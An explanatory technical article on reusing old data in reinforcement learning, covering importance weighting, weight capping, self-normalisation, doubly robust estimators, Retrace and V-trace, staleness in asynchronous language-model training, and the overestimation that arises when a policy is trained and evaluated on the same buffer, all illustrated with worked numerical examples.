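# Reusing an agent's own old data: does the bias-variance trade-off of off-policy learning carry over?

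## What does it mean for an agent to learn from its own old data?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to earn higher rewards later. Gathering experience takes time and computing power, so many agents store records of earlier attempts and train on them again. By then the agent has changed, so the records describe the behaviour of an earlier version. The standard remedy is to weight each old sample by how much more or less likely the present agent is to produce it than the old one was. These weights remove systematic error, or bias, but add random scatter, or variance. Limiting the weights reduces the variance but brings back some bias. Statisticians worked out this trade-off for a policy chosen without looking at the data, in an environment that stays the same. An agent that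 has already trained on the stored records does not fit that case, and a chatbot that trains on its conversations with the public does not fit it for further reasons.

### Policy, return and gradient

A policy is the rule by which an agent picks its next action. It is usually a probability distribution: π(a | s) stands for the probability of action a in situation, or state, s. Each action earns a reward, which may be zero, and leads to a new state. One recorded run is a trajectory, or rollout:

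τ = (s₀, a₀, r₀, s₁, a₁, r₁, …)

The return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, R(τ) = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, in which a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 can make later rewards count for less. Chance enters both the agent's choices and the environment's responses, so one policy yields different returns on different runs. The quantity to maximise is the average over all of them, the expected return:

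J(π) = E[R(τ)], with τ drawn from π

Most policies in use today are neural networks with a very large number of adjustable values, the parameters θ. To improve such a policy, a learner needs to know which small change in θ would raise J fastest. That direction is the policy gradient. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, a survey of the field, give the general theorem, and its most common practical form is

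∇J(θ) = E[ Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) · A(sₜ, aₜ) ], with trajectories drawn from π

The factor ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) is the direction to move the parameters to make that action more likely. The advantage A measures how much better the action turned out than the average for that situation, so the update raises the action's probability when A is positive and lowers it when A is negative. In practice, the learner averages these updates over a batch of recorded trajectories, takes a small step, and repeats.

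The gradient estimate must average over trajectories from the current policy. After one update, the policy has changed slightly, but the stored batch still comes from the previous policy, so a plain average over that batch does not estimate the new policy's gradient.

### Language models as policies

A language model writes text one token (a word or a fragment of a word) at a time, and at each position it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. That makes it a policy. In the correspondence that Yang and colleagues set out, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and the new state is the old one with that token appended. A whole response y = (y₁, …, yₙ) to a prompt x is a trajectory, and its probability is a product:

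π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) · π(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · π(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Appending a token is deterministic, so all the randomness comes from the model until it calls a tool or talks with a person. The tool's or person's reply then becomes part of the next state.

The reward usually comes only at the end of the response. It may be 1 for a correct answer to a mathematics problem and 0 for a wrong one, or a score from a second model that predicts human preferences. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) treats both as parts of post-training, which turns a model that only continues text into one that people can use.

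In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), one of the dominant methods for this work, the model writes several answers to the same prompt. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. If one answer in four is right, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, so the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The right answer then has an advantage of about +1.73, and each wrong one about −0.58. Every token in an answer gets that answer's advantage, whether or not the token contributed to the reward.

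### Bias, variance and mean squared error

A learner never observes J or its gradient directly; it has estimates from a finite number of samples. An estimator is a recipe for turning data into an estimate. Its bias is the gap between the truth and the average estimate over many repetitions of the whole exercise. Its variance is the average squared distance of the single estimates from their own average. The mean squared error, which is the average squared distance from the truth, is the sum of the two parts:

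mean squared error = bias² + variance

Suppose the true expected return of a policy is 10. Estimator A yields 4 or 16 with equal probability. Its average is 10, so its bias is zero, but its variance and mean squared error are both 36. Estimator B yields 7 or 9 with equal probability. Its average is 8, so its bias is −2. Its variance is 1 and its mean squared error is 4 + 1 = 5, so B is much better than A on a single try despite its bias.

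The ranking changes with more data. Averaging n independent estimates divides the variance by n but does not change the bias, so A's error becomes 36/n and B's becomes 4 + 1/n. B has the lower error up to eight estimates (4.125 against 4.5 at eight), and A has the lower error from nine onward. At a hundred, A's error is 0.36 while B's is still above 4. How much bias is worth accepting therefore depends on the amount of data.

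The same applies to gradients. High variance in the gradient estimate scatters a learner's updates around the right direction. Bias can move the learner steadily in a wrong direction, and a larger batch will not correct this.

### Behaviour policy, target policy and staleness

The behaviour policy is the one that generated a recorded sample. The target policy is the one that the sample is used to evaluate or improve. Data are on-policy if the two policies are the same and off-policy if they differ. Off-policy data can come from sources other than the agent, such as a human expert or another company's model.

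The boundary between on-policy and off-policy learning is less sharp in practice. In their survey, Yang and colleagues classify GRPO and its predecessor, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), as on-policy, although both can take several gradient steps on one batch. Strictly speaking, the batch is off-policy from the second step onwards. They use the on-policy label because the mismatch within one batch stays small and the learner then discards the batch.

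Staleness is the number of model updates between the policy that generated a sample and the policy being trained on it. For language models, this number can differ between tokens in the same response, because a system may load new parameters partway through generation. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (Li, Ling and colleagues, 2026) therefore averages staleness over the tokens and splits the average into the lag that builds up during generation and the lag that builds up while the finished response waits for the trainer. Suppose version 10 of a model writes the first half of an answer and version 12 writes the second half. The trainer is at version 12 when the answer is finished and at version 15 when it starts training on it. The mean staleness is (5 + 3)/2 = 4 updates, one from generation and three from waiting.

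The age of data is a rough guide to how much the policy that produced it differs from the current one. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* that the distance a policy moves in a given number of updates also depends on the learning rate, which scales each step. Very old data may also match the current policy, if the policy cycles through a few variants and returns to the one that produced that data.

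### Replay in a simulator

A replay buffer is a store of past experience from which a learner draws its training batches. *Revisiting Fundamentals of Experience Replay* (Fedus, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2020) traces the technique to Lin (1992). The buffer usually has a fixed size, each new record replaces the oldest, and the learner samples at random from the whole buffer. The best-known example is the Deep Q-Network (DQN), which learned to play Atari video games. Its buffer held one million transitions, each recording the state, action, reward and next state for a single step. DQN made one update for every four steps of play, so the oldest transition in a full buffer was 250,000 updates old.

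In the cycle that Fan and Ramadge (2021) describe in *Explaining Off-Policy Actor-Critic From A Bias-Variance Perspective*, the current policy produces a trajectory that goes into a buffer, the learner updates on samples from the buffer, and the new policy produces the next trajectory. They place replay between learning only from a fixed archive, which has a large mismatch between policies but low sampling variance, and learning only from fresh data, which has a small mismatch but high variance. Simulators make the errors from old data easier to study, because researchers can run the current policy and compare its actual returns with those predicted from that data.

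### Asynchronous training of language models

Old data can also be a by-product of keeping expensive hardware busy. *DORA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which describes a training system at the Chinese company Meituan, reports that generating responses takes 50 to 80 per cent of each training step. The longest one per cent of responses can be more than ten times as long as the median. A synchronous system waits for the last response before it updates the model, leaving most of its processors idle. An asynchronous system lets generation and training proceed at their own pace.

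Staleness then arises in two ways. If generation runs ahead of the learner, finished responses pile up and grow older with every update. If generation falls behind, as it does on long responses, the learner updates the parameters before a response is finished. To handle this, some systems interrupt the response, load the new parameters and continue, so a single response can come from several policies. DORA instead keeps several versions of the model running side by side, so that each response comes from only one. It also accepts a response only if the version that generated it is at most K versions behind the trainer. Hu and colleagues used DORA to train a model with 560 billion parameters, so stale data are used in industrial practice as well as in experiments.

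Some researchers reuse responses on purpose, with a replay buffer like DQN's. The buffer has to hold much more recent data than DQN's, because language models change quickly with each gradient step. In *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO*, Yoo, Park and colleagues (2026) delete every response beyond a set age and add replayed responses to a batch of new ones. The case for replay is weaker here than in robotics, where each trial occupies a physical machine, because a language model needs only more computation to produce another answer to the same prompt.

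### Training on deployment logs

A deployment log records a released system's outputs and how users or other systems responded. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) represent each entry as a triple of the conversation so far, the model's response, and the user's next message. A long conversation yields many overlapping triples, and they got some 50,000 from about 14,000 conversations.

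Such a triple doesn't include a reward. A user who writes "I said YES or NO only" is plainly criticizing the answer, but the learner has to infer that from the words, and many follow-ups contain no judgment of the answer. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) allows that a user's message may provide no reliable basis for a lasting change to the model.

The age of the data depends on the operator. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report releasing a new version of a coding assistant as often as every five hours to keep the logs almost on-policy. But an archive of conversations may be years old and may come from a different model.

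### Assumptions of the classical analysis

The classical theory developed around off-policy evaluation, which uses data from one policy, the behaviour policy, to estimate how well another, the target policy, would perform. *Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2016) judges an estimator by its mean squared error and treats the behaviour policies as known. They must be known to calculate the importance weights, because each weight is the probability of a sample under the target policy divided by its probability under the behaviour policy. A training system can save the behaviour policy's probabilities during generation, and the one that Li and colleagues describe does so for every token. Logs often lack these probabilities. Kleine Buening and colleagues used conversations from GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, whose token probabilities were not available, so they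 accepted a biased objective.

The theory also requires coverage, which means that in every state the behaviour policy must have some chance of taking any action the target policy might take (*Intrinsically Efficient, Stable, and Bounded Off-Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, 2019). If a shop's old pricing program never offered a discount, its records contain nothing about how customers respond to discounts, and no weighting of those records can supply the missing information. An action with a probability of one in a billion satisfies the condition, but a log of a thousand entries will almost certainly contain no examples of it.

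The environment and the reward must also be the same as when the data were collected. The weight contains only the two policies because the environment's probabilities are the same in the numerator and denominator and cancel. If the environment has changed, they no longer cancel. This is not a concern in a fixed simulator. For a language model that gives a single response, moving to the next state only appends text, so that step cannot change, but the prompts can, and so can the standard by which a grader or user judges the response.

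Lastly, the target policy must be independent of the samples. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls the target policy "prescribed", meaning that the analyst fixes it before looking at the data. The textbook result that weighting removes bias depends on this independence, as Ying, Hao and colleagues (2022) stress in *On the Reuse Bias in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*. A learning algorithm uses the buffer to produce a policy, so the policy depends on the same samples that are then used to evaluate it. The samples in a buffer also depend on one another, because each trajectory comes from a policy that earlier trajectories helped to shape, whereas the standard set-up assumes that a single behaviour policy generates them independently.

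Replay has always had this difficulty. DQN trained on transitions generated by earlier versions of the same network, and Fan and Ramadge remark that the fixed behaviour policy assumed in theory rarely exists in practice. Self-generated data also has an advantage over outside data, because the agent can record how probable each sample was when it produced it. If the trade-off takes a different form for language models and deployed assistants, something besides learning from their own output must contribute, such as the length of their responses or the reactions of their users.

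## What is gained and lost when old samples are reweighted?

Reweighting old samples is a form of importance sampling, the standard method for estimating an average under one probability distribution from samples of another. *Eligibility Traces for Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (Precup, Sutton and Singh, 2000) adapted the method to agents that act over many steps, and many later corrections for old data build on the versions it introduced.

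### Why the weights remove bias

Take a single decision, and write b for the behaviour policy, π for the target policy and r(a) for the reward of action a. The importance weight is then w(a) = π(a)/b(a), and with n recorded actions the estimator is

V̂ = (1/n) · Σᵢ w(aᵢ) r(aᵢ)

Its average over repeated draws from b equals the true value under π:

E_b[w(a) r(a)] = Σₐ b(a) · [π(a)/b(a)] · r(a)

= Σₐ π(a) r(a) = E_π[r(a)]

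Weighting each old sample by the ratio of its target probability to its behaviour probability gives an unbiased estimate if the behaviour policy had some chance of taking every action the target policy might take. The behaviour probabilities then cancel in the expectation. This proof assumes that π(a), the target policy's probability of taking action a, is a fixed number, so the target policy must be independent of the samples.

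Suppose the old policy picks action B 10 per cent of the time and action A otherwise, while the current policy picks B 90 per cent of the time. The reward is 1 for B and 0 for A, so the current policy's true value is 0.9, but a plain average of the old rewards is about 0.1. Reweighting multiplies each reward by the action's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the old one, which is 0.9/0.1 = 9 for B and 0.1/0.9 = 1/9 for A. If ten old samples contain one B, the weighted estimate is 9/10 = 0.9, the true value. If they contain no B, which happens 35 per cent of the time, the estimate is 0. If they contain two, it is 1.8, although no policy's true value can exceed 1.

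A weighted sample equals 9 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise, so its variance is 0.1 × 81 − 0.9² = 7.29. A fresh sample from the current policy has a variance of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, so averaging 81 old samples gives an estimate as precise as one fresh sample.

### Capping the weight

Truncation replaces w with min(w, c) for some cap c. With a cap of 3, a sample is worth 3 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise. The average falls to 0.3, a bias of −0.6, and the per-sample variance falls from 7.29 to 0.81. The two mean squared errors are

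full weights: 7.29/n

capped at 3: 0.36 + 0.81/n

The capped estimate has a lower error than the full weights with fewer than 18 samples, an equal error at 18, and a higher error beyond that. At 100 samples, the full weights have an error of 0.07, while the capped estimate's error can never fall below 0.36.

The best cap depends on the amount of data. In this example, a cap of c gives a bias of 0.1c − 0.9 and a variance of 0.09c²/n, and the sum of the squared bias and the variance is smallest at c = 9n/(n + 9). That is 4.5 for nine samples, 6 for eighteen and about 8.3 for a hundred. A learner can rarely calculate the best cap, because it generally depends on the rewards the learner is trying to estimate. The direction of the bias is easier to predict, because a cap reduces the weight of actions that the current policy favours much more than the old one did, which pulls the estimate towards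 the old policy's value.

### Variance and the chi-square divergence

The average weight under b is always 1, so the variance of the weights is

Var_b(w) = E_b[w²] − 1 = Σₐ π(a)²/b(a) − 1 = χ²(π‖b)

The variance of the weights equals the chi-square divergence, χ², between the two policies, which in the example is 0.81/0.1 + 0.01/0.9 − 1 = 7.11. *Policy Optimization via Importance Sampling* (Metelli, Faccio and colleagues, 2018) proves that if no reward exceeds M in size, the variance of the weighted estimate from n samples is at most M²(1 + χ²)/n. Here the bound is 8.11/n, not far above the actual variance of 7.29/n. The paper also proves that, with 95 per cent confidence, the true value is no lower than the estimate minus a margin of M·√(19(1 + χ²)/n). In the example, that margin is 1.24 for a hundred samples, which is more than the whole range of possible rewards, and 0.39 for a thousand.

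The bound does not depend on which actions are rewarded. If A gave a reward of 1 and B gave 0, the weights and the chi-square divergence would be the same, but the per-sample variance would be 0.0011, well below the 0.09 of fresh samples, because the old policy takes the rewarding action more often than the current one does. *A First Course in Monte Carlo Methods* (2024) notes more generally that importance sampling can beat direct sampling, but that a suitable sampling distribution is hard to find. A learner that improves is usually in the unfavourable position, because its new policy prefers high-reward actions that the old policy tried too rarely.

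Sanz-Alonso and Wang (2020), in *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling*, show that a sample size on the order of 1 + χ² is sufficient and, in the worst case, necessary. To prove necessity, they construct a reward that differs only on outcomes with very large weights. A small batch will almost certainly contain none of those outcomes, even though the target policy often produces them. The same problem occurs in the two-action example, where 1 + χ² is about 8 and eight old samples contain no B 43 per cent of the time.

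The chi-square divergence can be infinite even when the behaviour policy covers every action the target policy might take. For example, a robot's behaviour and target policies might both draw a steering angle from a bell curve, which gives every angle some chance. By a formula from Sanz-Alonso and Wang, the divergence is infinite if the target's curve has at least twice the variance of the behaviour policy's. The weighted estimate remains unbiased, but the bound no longer limits its error.

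### Long trajectories

An agent that acts T times needs a weight for the whole trajectory, which is the product of the ratios for the single steps:

w(τ) = ∏ₜ π(aₜ | sₜ)/b(aₜ | sₜ)

If the policies have the same chi-square divergence χ² in every state, each step multiplies the expected squared weight by 1 + χ², giving (1 + χ²)^T after T steps. In the two-action example, the expected squared weight is 8.11 after one decision and about 1.2 billion after ten.

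Small differences between policies also compound. If one policy chooses between two actions with equal probability and another picks the first action 55 per cent of the time, their chi-square divergence is 0.01. Over 1,000 steps, the second moment of the weights is 1.01^1000, or about 21,000. Researchers call this exponential growth the curse of horizon. *Value-Aware Importance Weighting for Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (De Asis, Graves and Sutton, 2023) describes it as the worst case, and it need not occur if the policies differ in only a few states.

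The average weight is still 1 after a thousand steps, but very few trajectories have a weight near 1. With the two coins, the median weight is about 1/150, and a few trajectories with enormous weights bring the average up to 1. A batch that misses them has only small weights, so its estimate and measured variance are both low. This is one reason *The sample size required in importance sampling* (2015) warns against using a sample's variance to decide whether the estimate has settled.

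The rarest trajectories dominate the variance, so it can overstate how much data an acceptable estimate needs. The same work puts the required number of samples at roughly exp(D), where D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of the weight under the target policy. The actual number can differ by a factor that depends on how much the logarithm fluctuates. For the two coins, D is about 5 after 1,000 steps, so exp(D) is about 150, far below 21,000, though the fluctuations could multiply or divide it by twenty or more. But D grows in proportion to the number of steps, T, so the required number of samples is still exponential in T. *Importance Sampling* (2015) gives both rules: the number of samples grows linearly with the chi-square divergence and exponentially with the Kullback-Leibler divergence.

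### Per-decision weights

A reward cannot depend on actions that the agent has not yet taken. Precup and colleagues therefore weight each reward only by the ratios up to that point:

V̂ = Σₜ γᵗ · (ρ₀ρ₁…ρₜ) · rₜ, where ρₜ = π(aₜ | sₜ)/b(aₜ | sₜ)

This per-decision estimator is still unbiased, because the ratios it leaves out average 1 regardless of what happened before them. If the agent faces the two-action choice twice, the term for the first reward has a variance of 8.1 × 8.11 − 0.81, or about 65, with whole-trajectory weights and 7.29 with per-decision weights. Late rewards are still multiplied by nearly the full product of ratios. If the only reward comes at the end, as it usually does when a language model answers a question, the two estimators are identical.

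Precup and colleagues compared the methods on 100 randomly built problems with 100 states and two actions each. The target policy picked the first action 80 per cent of the time. Ordinary importance sampling learned slowly and had high variance. Per-decision weights were fairly efficient in the long run when the behaviour policy chose evenly between the actions, but slow when it chose the second action 80 per cent of the time. The best method overall was tree backup, which uses no ratios. It multiplies by the target policy's probabilities alone and uses current value estimates for the actions not taken, so it works even when nobody recorded the behaviour policy's probabilities.

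### Self-normalised weights

Self-normalised, or weighted, importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights instead of by n:

V̂ = Σᵢ wᵢrᵢ / Σᵢ wᵢ

A very large weight now appears in the denominator as well as the numerator, so it can no longer push the estimate outside the range of the observed rewards. However, the estimate is biased in small samples. With a single sample, the weight cancels and the estimate is just the old reward, which averages 0.1 in the two-action example. With ten samples, the bias is about −0.30, and nearly all of it comes from batches that contain no B.

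The bias from self-normalising the weights shrinks as data accumulate, unlike the bias from a fixed cap. Sanz-Alonso and Wang cite a worst-case bound of 4(1 + χ²)/n on both the bias and the mean squared error, for rewards between −1 and 1. In experiments by Precup and colleagues, self-normalised importance sampling did much better than the ordinary version. Combining self-normalisation with per-decision weights gave disappointing results, which they called surprising.

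On long trajectories, self-normalisation prevents absurd estimates but does not restore the missing information. Sanz-Alonso and Wang describe a "weight collapse" in high-dimensional problems, where the largest normalised weight approaches 1 unless the sample size grows exponentially with the dimension. The estimate then approaches the return of a single trajectory.

### Effective sample size

The effective sample size turns the spread of the weights into a number of samples. Metelli and colleagues give the definition and the usual estimate from a batch:

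ESS = n/(1 + χ²), estimated by (Σᵢ wᵢ)²/Σᵢ wᵢ²

The estimated effective sample size is n if all the weights are equal and close to 1 if one weight dominates. For a hundred old samples with ten Bs, the weights sum to 100 and their squares sum to 811, so the effective sample size is about 12.

The effective sample size has two weaknesses. First, it can be high even when the batch lacks the action that the target policy usually takes. Ten old samples without a single B all have the weight 1/9, so the estimated effective sample size is 10, the maximum, while the estimated value is 0 instead of 0.9. Second, it ignores the rewards, and *A First Course in Monte Carlo Methods* cautions that it cannot fully describe the accuracy for any particular quantity. In the two-action example, the self-normalised estimate from a very large old sample is about as accurate as one from the same number of fresh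 samples, although the effective sample size is only an eighth of that number. A low value is therefore a useful warning, but the measure cannot prove that the batch covers what the target policy does.

### Doubly robust estimators

Another way to reduce the variance is to predict the rewards and apply the weights only to the errors in the prediction. Jiang and Li (2015), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, extended this idea from single decisions to sequences. For one decision the estimate from each sample is

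V̂ = Σₐ π(a) r̂(a) + w(a) · [r − r̂(a)]

where r̂ is a model of the reward. Suppose the model predicts 0.8 for B and 0 for A. On its own it would put the current policy's value at 0.72. A recorded A leaves that figure as it is, and a recorded B raises it to 0.72 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.52. The average is 0.1 × 2.52 + 0.9 × 0.72 = 0.9, so the correction removes the model's bias. The variance is 0.29 instead of 7.29. A poor model leaves the estimate unbiased but can make it noisier than having no model: if the model predicted 3 for B, the variance would be about 29.

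For a sequence, Jiang and Li apply the same correction at every step, using a model of the expected future return instead of the reward model. Per-decision weighting is the special case in which the model always predicts zero. By their variance formula, a perfect model eliminates the variance from the old policy's choice of action, but not the randomness in the rewards or the environment, which the squared weights still multiply. If B's reward were 0 or 2 with equal chance, the average would still be 1, but that randomness alone would add 0.1 × 81 × 1 = 8.1 to the per-sample variance. The model must also be learned from data other than the samples being weighted.

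The table compares the estimators for the two-action example.

| Estimator | Bias, 10 samples | Mean squared error, 10 samples | Mean squared error, 100 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old rewards, no weights | −0.80 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Full weights | 0 | 0.73 | 0.073 |
| Weights capped at 3 | −0.60 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| Self-normalised weights | −0.30 | 0.28 | 0.002 |
| Doubly robust, model predicts 0.8 for B | 0 | 0.029 | 0.003 |
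| Fresh samples from the current policy | 0 | 0.009 | 0.0009 |

With ten samples, full weights are slightly worse than no weights. Self-normalised weights do unusually well here because each action always gives the same reward, so the ranking of the methods would change with noisier rewards.

De Asis and colleagues use the current value estimates to choose the weights, looking for those with the lowest variance that average to 1 and give the right expected value for the estimates. With two actions, these are the ordinary importance sampling weights. In random problems with up to 32,768 actions, the variance of ordinary importance sampling rose steeply with the number of actions, while the new estimator's variance fell. Over several steps, the method becomes biased if the value estimates are wrong.

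### Retrace and V-trace

Many agents do not average whole returns. They store an estimate Q(s, a) of the return that follows from taking action a in state s, and correct it after each step by a fraction of the temporal-difference error:

δₜ = rₜ + γ · Σₐ π(a | sₜ₊₁) Q(sₜ₊₁, a) − Q(sₜ, aₜ)

The temporal-difference error is the difference between the old estimate and a new one based on the reward just received and the estimates for the next state. To learn faster, the agent can also use the errors from later steps. Each later error needs a weight for the actions in between, so the calculation again includes a product of ratios.

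*Safe and Efficient Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Munos, Harutyunyan and colleagues, 2016) introduced Retrace, which caps each of these ratios at 1 so that their product cannot explode. The cap does not change the final answer, because once Q is correct, every temporal-difference error averages zero, whatever its weight. Munos and colleagues prove that the expected update shrinks the largest error in Q to at most γ times its previous size, however different the two policies are, provided the agent keeps a separate value for each state and action. However, the cap slows learning when the weights are small, because a late reward then affects earlier estimates only through the estimates in between, which may be wrong for a long time. Tree backup also converges to the correct values, but it shrinks the weights even when the two policies are identical, so it makes less use of later rewards.

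V-trace does change the answer. Espeholt, Soyer and colleagues (2018), in *IMPALA*, designed it for a DeepMind system in which many machines gather experience with slightly outdated copies of the policy. It learns only V(s), the value of a state, so the very first action also needs a weight. V-trace has a cap ρ̄ for the weight on each temporal-difference error and a separate cap c̄ for the product that carries later errors back. The cap c̄ affects only the speed of learning. The cap ρ̄ determines the policy whose value V-trace finds, which picks each action with a probability proportional to

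min(ρ̄ · b(a | s), π(a | s))

With a cap of 3 in the two-action example, these quantities are 0.3 for B and 0.1 for A. V-trace therefore converges to the value of a policy that picks B 75 per cent of the time, which is 0.75. This is much closer to 0.9 than the plain capped average, which gives 0.3, because V-trace in effect also divides by the average capped weight. With a cap of 1, V-trace converges to 0.5.

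Espeholt and colleagues found that capping the weights at 1 worked better than capping them at 10 or 100, so the lower variance outweighed a substantial bias. They trained agents on five tasks in a three-dimensional simulator and, in one condition, drew half of every batch from a replay buffer. On all five tasks, V-trace scored higher with replay than without it, while agents without any correction scored lower. On a laser-tag task with replay, V-trace scored 34.5 and the uncorrected agent 2.8. A simpler method that weighted only the policy update did better than V-trace on one of the mazes. Each score averages only the three best settings, so the exact margins mean little.

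The variance of an update also depends on where the weight is placed. Graves and Ghiassian (2022), in *Importance Sampling Placement in Off-Policy Temporal-Difference Algorithms*, compare weighting only the new estimate with weighting the whole temporal-difference error, which is the new estimate minus the old one. The two updates have the same average. In the two-action example with V already at 0.9, the variance is 7.29 when only the reward is weighted and 0.09 when the whole error is. In their test of ten algorithms on a task with eight states, weighting the whole error did better in almost every case.

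Chen and Maguluri (2026), in *Non-Asymptotic Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Algorithms*, a survey, analyse off-policy temporal-difference learning as one case of a general noisy iteration. With a constant step size α, their bound on the mean squared error after k updates has the form

C₁ · (1 − C₂α)ᵏ + C₃ · α

The first term is bias left over from the starting estimate, which disappears as learning proceeds, and the second is variance, which remains. A larger step removes the initial bias sooner but leaves more variance. This initial bias is different from the bias in V-trace's limit, which no number of updates removes. Chen and Maguluri write that methods which modify the ratios, including Retrace and tree backup, introduce "bias in the limit". That is true of V-trace with a finite ρ̄ but not of Retrace or tree backup, since Munos and colleagues prove that both have the correct Q as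 their limit.

### Samples from several old policies

A replay buffer usually contains data from many versions of the agent. The obvious approach is to weight each sample by the policy that produced it and then average. This is unbiased, but one very different old policy can ruin the whole estimate. The balance heuristic instead divides by the average probability under all the policies in the buffer. With m policies that contributed equally many samples, the weight is

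w(x) = π(x) / [(1/m) · Σⱼ bⱼ(x)]

The weight doesn't depend on which of the m policies in the buffer produced the sample. Montenegro, Venturelli and colleagues (2026), in *Reusing Past Samples in Proximal Policy Optimization*, point out that the weight can never exceed m if the target policy is one of those m policies. However, the learner needs each sample's probability under every policy in the buffer.

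Suppose the buffer holds n samples from the old policy of the two-action example and n from the current one. The average probability of B under the two policies is 0.5, so every B has a weight of 1.8 and every A a weight of 0.2. The variance of the estimate is 0.146/n, compared with 1.845/n when each sample's weight is computed from the policy that generated it. But the n fresh samples alone would give 0.09/n, so adding the old data makes the estimate worse. Dividing by the sum of the weights instead reduces the variance of the pooled estimate to about 0.006/n for large n, which is lower than with the fresh samples alone.

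*Importance Sampling Done Right with Off-Policy Data in Fully-Utilized LLM RL Systems* (Tong, Li and Sheng, 2026) quotes a theorem that allows for such a loss. The variance of the balance heuristic can exceed that of any other way of sharing the weight among the policies by at most (1/n_min − 1/n_total)·μ², where n_min is the smallest number of samples from any one policy, n_total is the total number of samples and μ is the true value. With n samples from each of the two policies, this limit is 0.405/n, several times the variance of the fresh samples.

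Tong and colleagues also describe a difficulty that arises when a language model receives new parameters partway through a response. The probability that a particular version writes a particular token then depends on the timing of the whole computer system, and nobody can calculate it. The learner can still divide by the probability that each token had when the model produced it. This estimate is unbiased for a fixed target, but it lacks the balance heuristic's protection against extreme weights.

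## Do the weights still remove bias when the policy was trained on the same samples?

Importance weighting assumes that the policy is independent of the samples used to evaluate it. Training a policy on a buffer and then evaluating it on the same buffer breaks this assumption, and the resulting estimate is usually too high. The overestimate grows with the variance of the estimates the learner optimises, so some of the variance in the classical analysis becomes bias.

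### Where the proof fails

Suppose the buffer holds a single trajectory τ from the behaviour policy b, and write P(τ | π) for the probability that policy π produces τ. For a fixed target policy π, the behaviour probabilities cancel and the weighted estimate averages Σ_τ P(τ | π) · R(τ), which is J(π) because all the probabilities in the sum belong to the same policy. Now let the learner choose its policy after seeing τ, and call its choice π_τ. The behaviour probabilities still cancel, but they leave

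Σ_τ P(τ | π_τ) · R(τ)

Each term now uses a different policy, the one the learner would have chosen after seeing that trajectory. The probabilities may not add up to 1, and the sum is not the expected return of any one policy. A learner makes high-return trajectories more likely, so the sum multiplies the largest returns by inflated probabilities. A larger buffer has the same problem, because the policy depends on every trajectory in it.

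For example, suppose actions A and B each give a reward of 1 with probability 1/2 and 0 otherwise. A uniform policy supplies two samples, and the learner keeps whichever of "always A" and "always B" has the higher weighted estimate. A sample has weight 2 for the policy that takes the recorded action and 0 for the other, so with two samples, a policy's estimate is the number of times its action was rewarded.

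| Outcome of the two samples | Probability | Higher estimate | Lower estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither paid | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| One paid | 1/2 | 1 | 0 |
| Both paid, different actions | 1/8 | 1 | 1 |
| Both paid, same action | 1/8 | 2 | 0 |

The estimates for "always A" and "always B" each average 0.5, their true value. But the winner's estimate averages 1/2 + 1/8 + 2/8 = 0.875, while its true value is still 0.5. The winner's average weight is 1.375 instead of 1. The excess of 0.375 falls to 0.18 with ten samples and 0.06 with a hundred, roughly in proportion to 1/√n. Agents that take the highest of several noisy action values overestimate for the same reason.

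Overestimation is harmful mainly because it raises some policies' estimates more than others. Policies far from the old one have noisier estimates, so they more often score highest by chance. Suppose the old policy took A 90 per cent of the time and B the rest, and that A gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.5. With ten samples, each rewarded B has a weight of 10, so it adds 10/10 = 1 to the estimate for "always B". The estimate for "always A" can exceed 1 only if all ten samples are rewarded As. A single rewarded B is therefore almost always enough to make "always B" look better, and the learner picks the worse action about 38 per cent of the time.

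### Reuse bias

Ying and colleagues define the reuse error as the estimated return of the trained policy minus its true return, and the reuse bias as the average of that error over buffers. If D is the buffer, π_D the policy trained on it and Ĵ_D the weighted estimate computed from it,

reuse bias = E[Ĵ_D(π_D) − J(π_D)]

They first consider a learner that picks the policy with the highest estimate from some set. Its reuse bias is never negative, and it is zero only if the same policy would win on every possible buffer. The proof uses a second buffer D′, drawn in the same way but not used to train π_D:

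E[J(π_D)] = E[Ĵ_D′(π_D)] ≤ E[Ĵ_D′(π_D′)] = E[Ĵ_D(π_D)]

The first equality holds because π_D does not depend on D′, so the weights are unbiased on D′. The inequality holds because π_D′ has the highest estimate on D′. The last equality holds because the two buffers have the same distribution.

Real learners rarely find the optimum. They take gradient steps, so the second theorem covers one step of size α from a policy that is independent of the buffer. If ĝ is the estimated gradient, the proof gives, for small steps,

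reuse bias ≈ α · (E[‖ĝ‖²] − ‖E[ĝ]‖²) = α · Var(ĝ)

The step follows both the true gradient and the noise in its estimate. Moving along the noise raises the return estimated from the same buffer, but on average it doesn't raise the true return. In the two-action example, suppose the policy has one parameter, the log-odds of choosing A, and starts at even odds. The variance of the gradient estimate is 1/16, so a step of size 1 should raise the estimated return about 0.0625 above the true value; the exact figure is 0.062. Further steps on the same two samples bring the excess towards 0.375.

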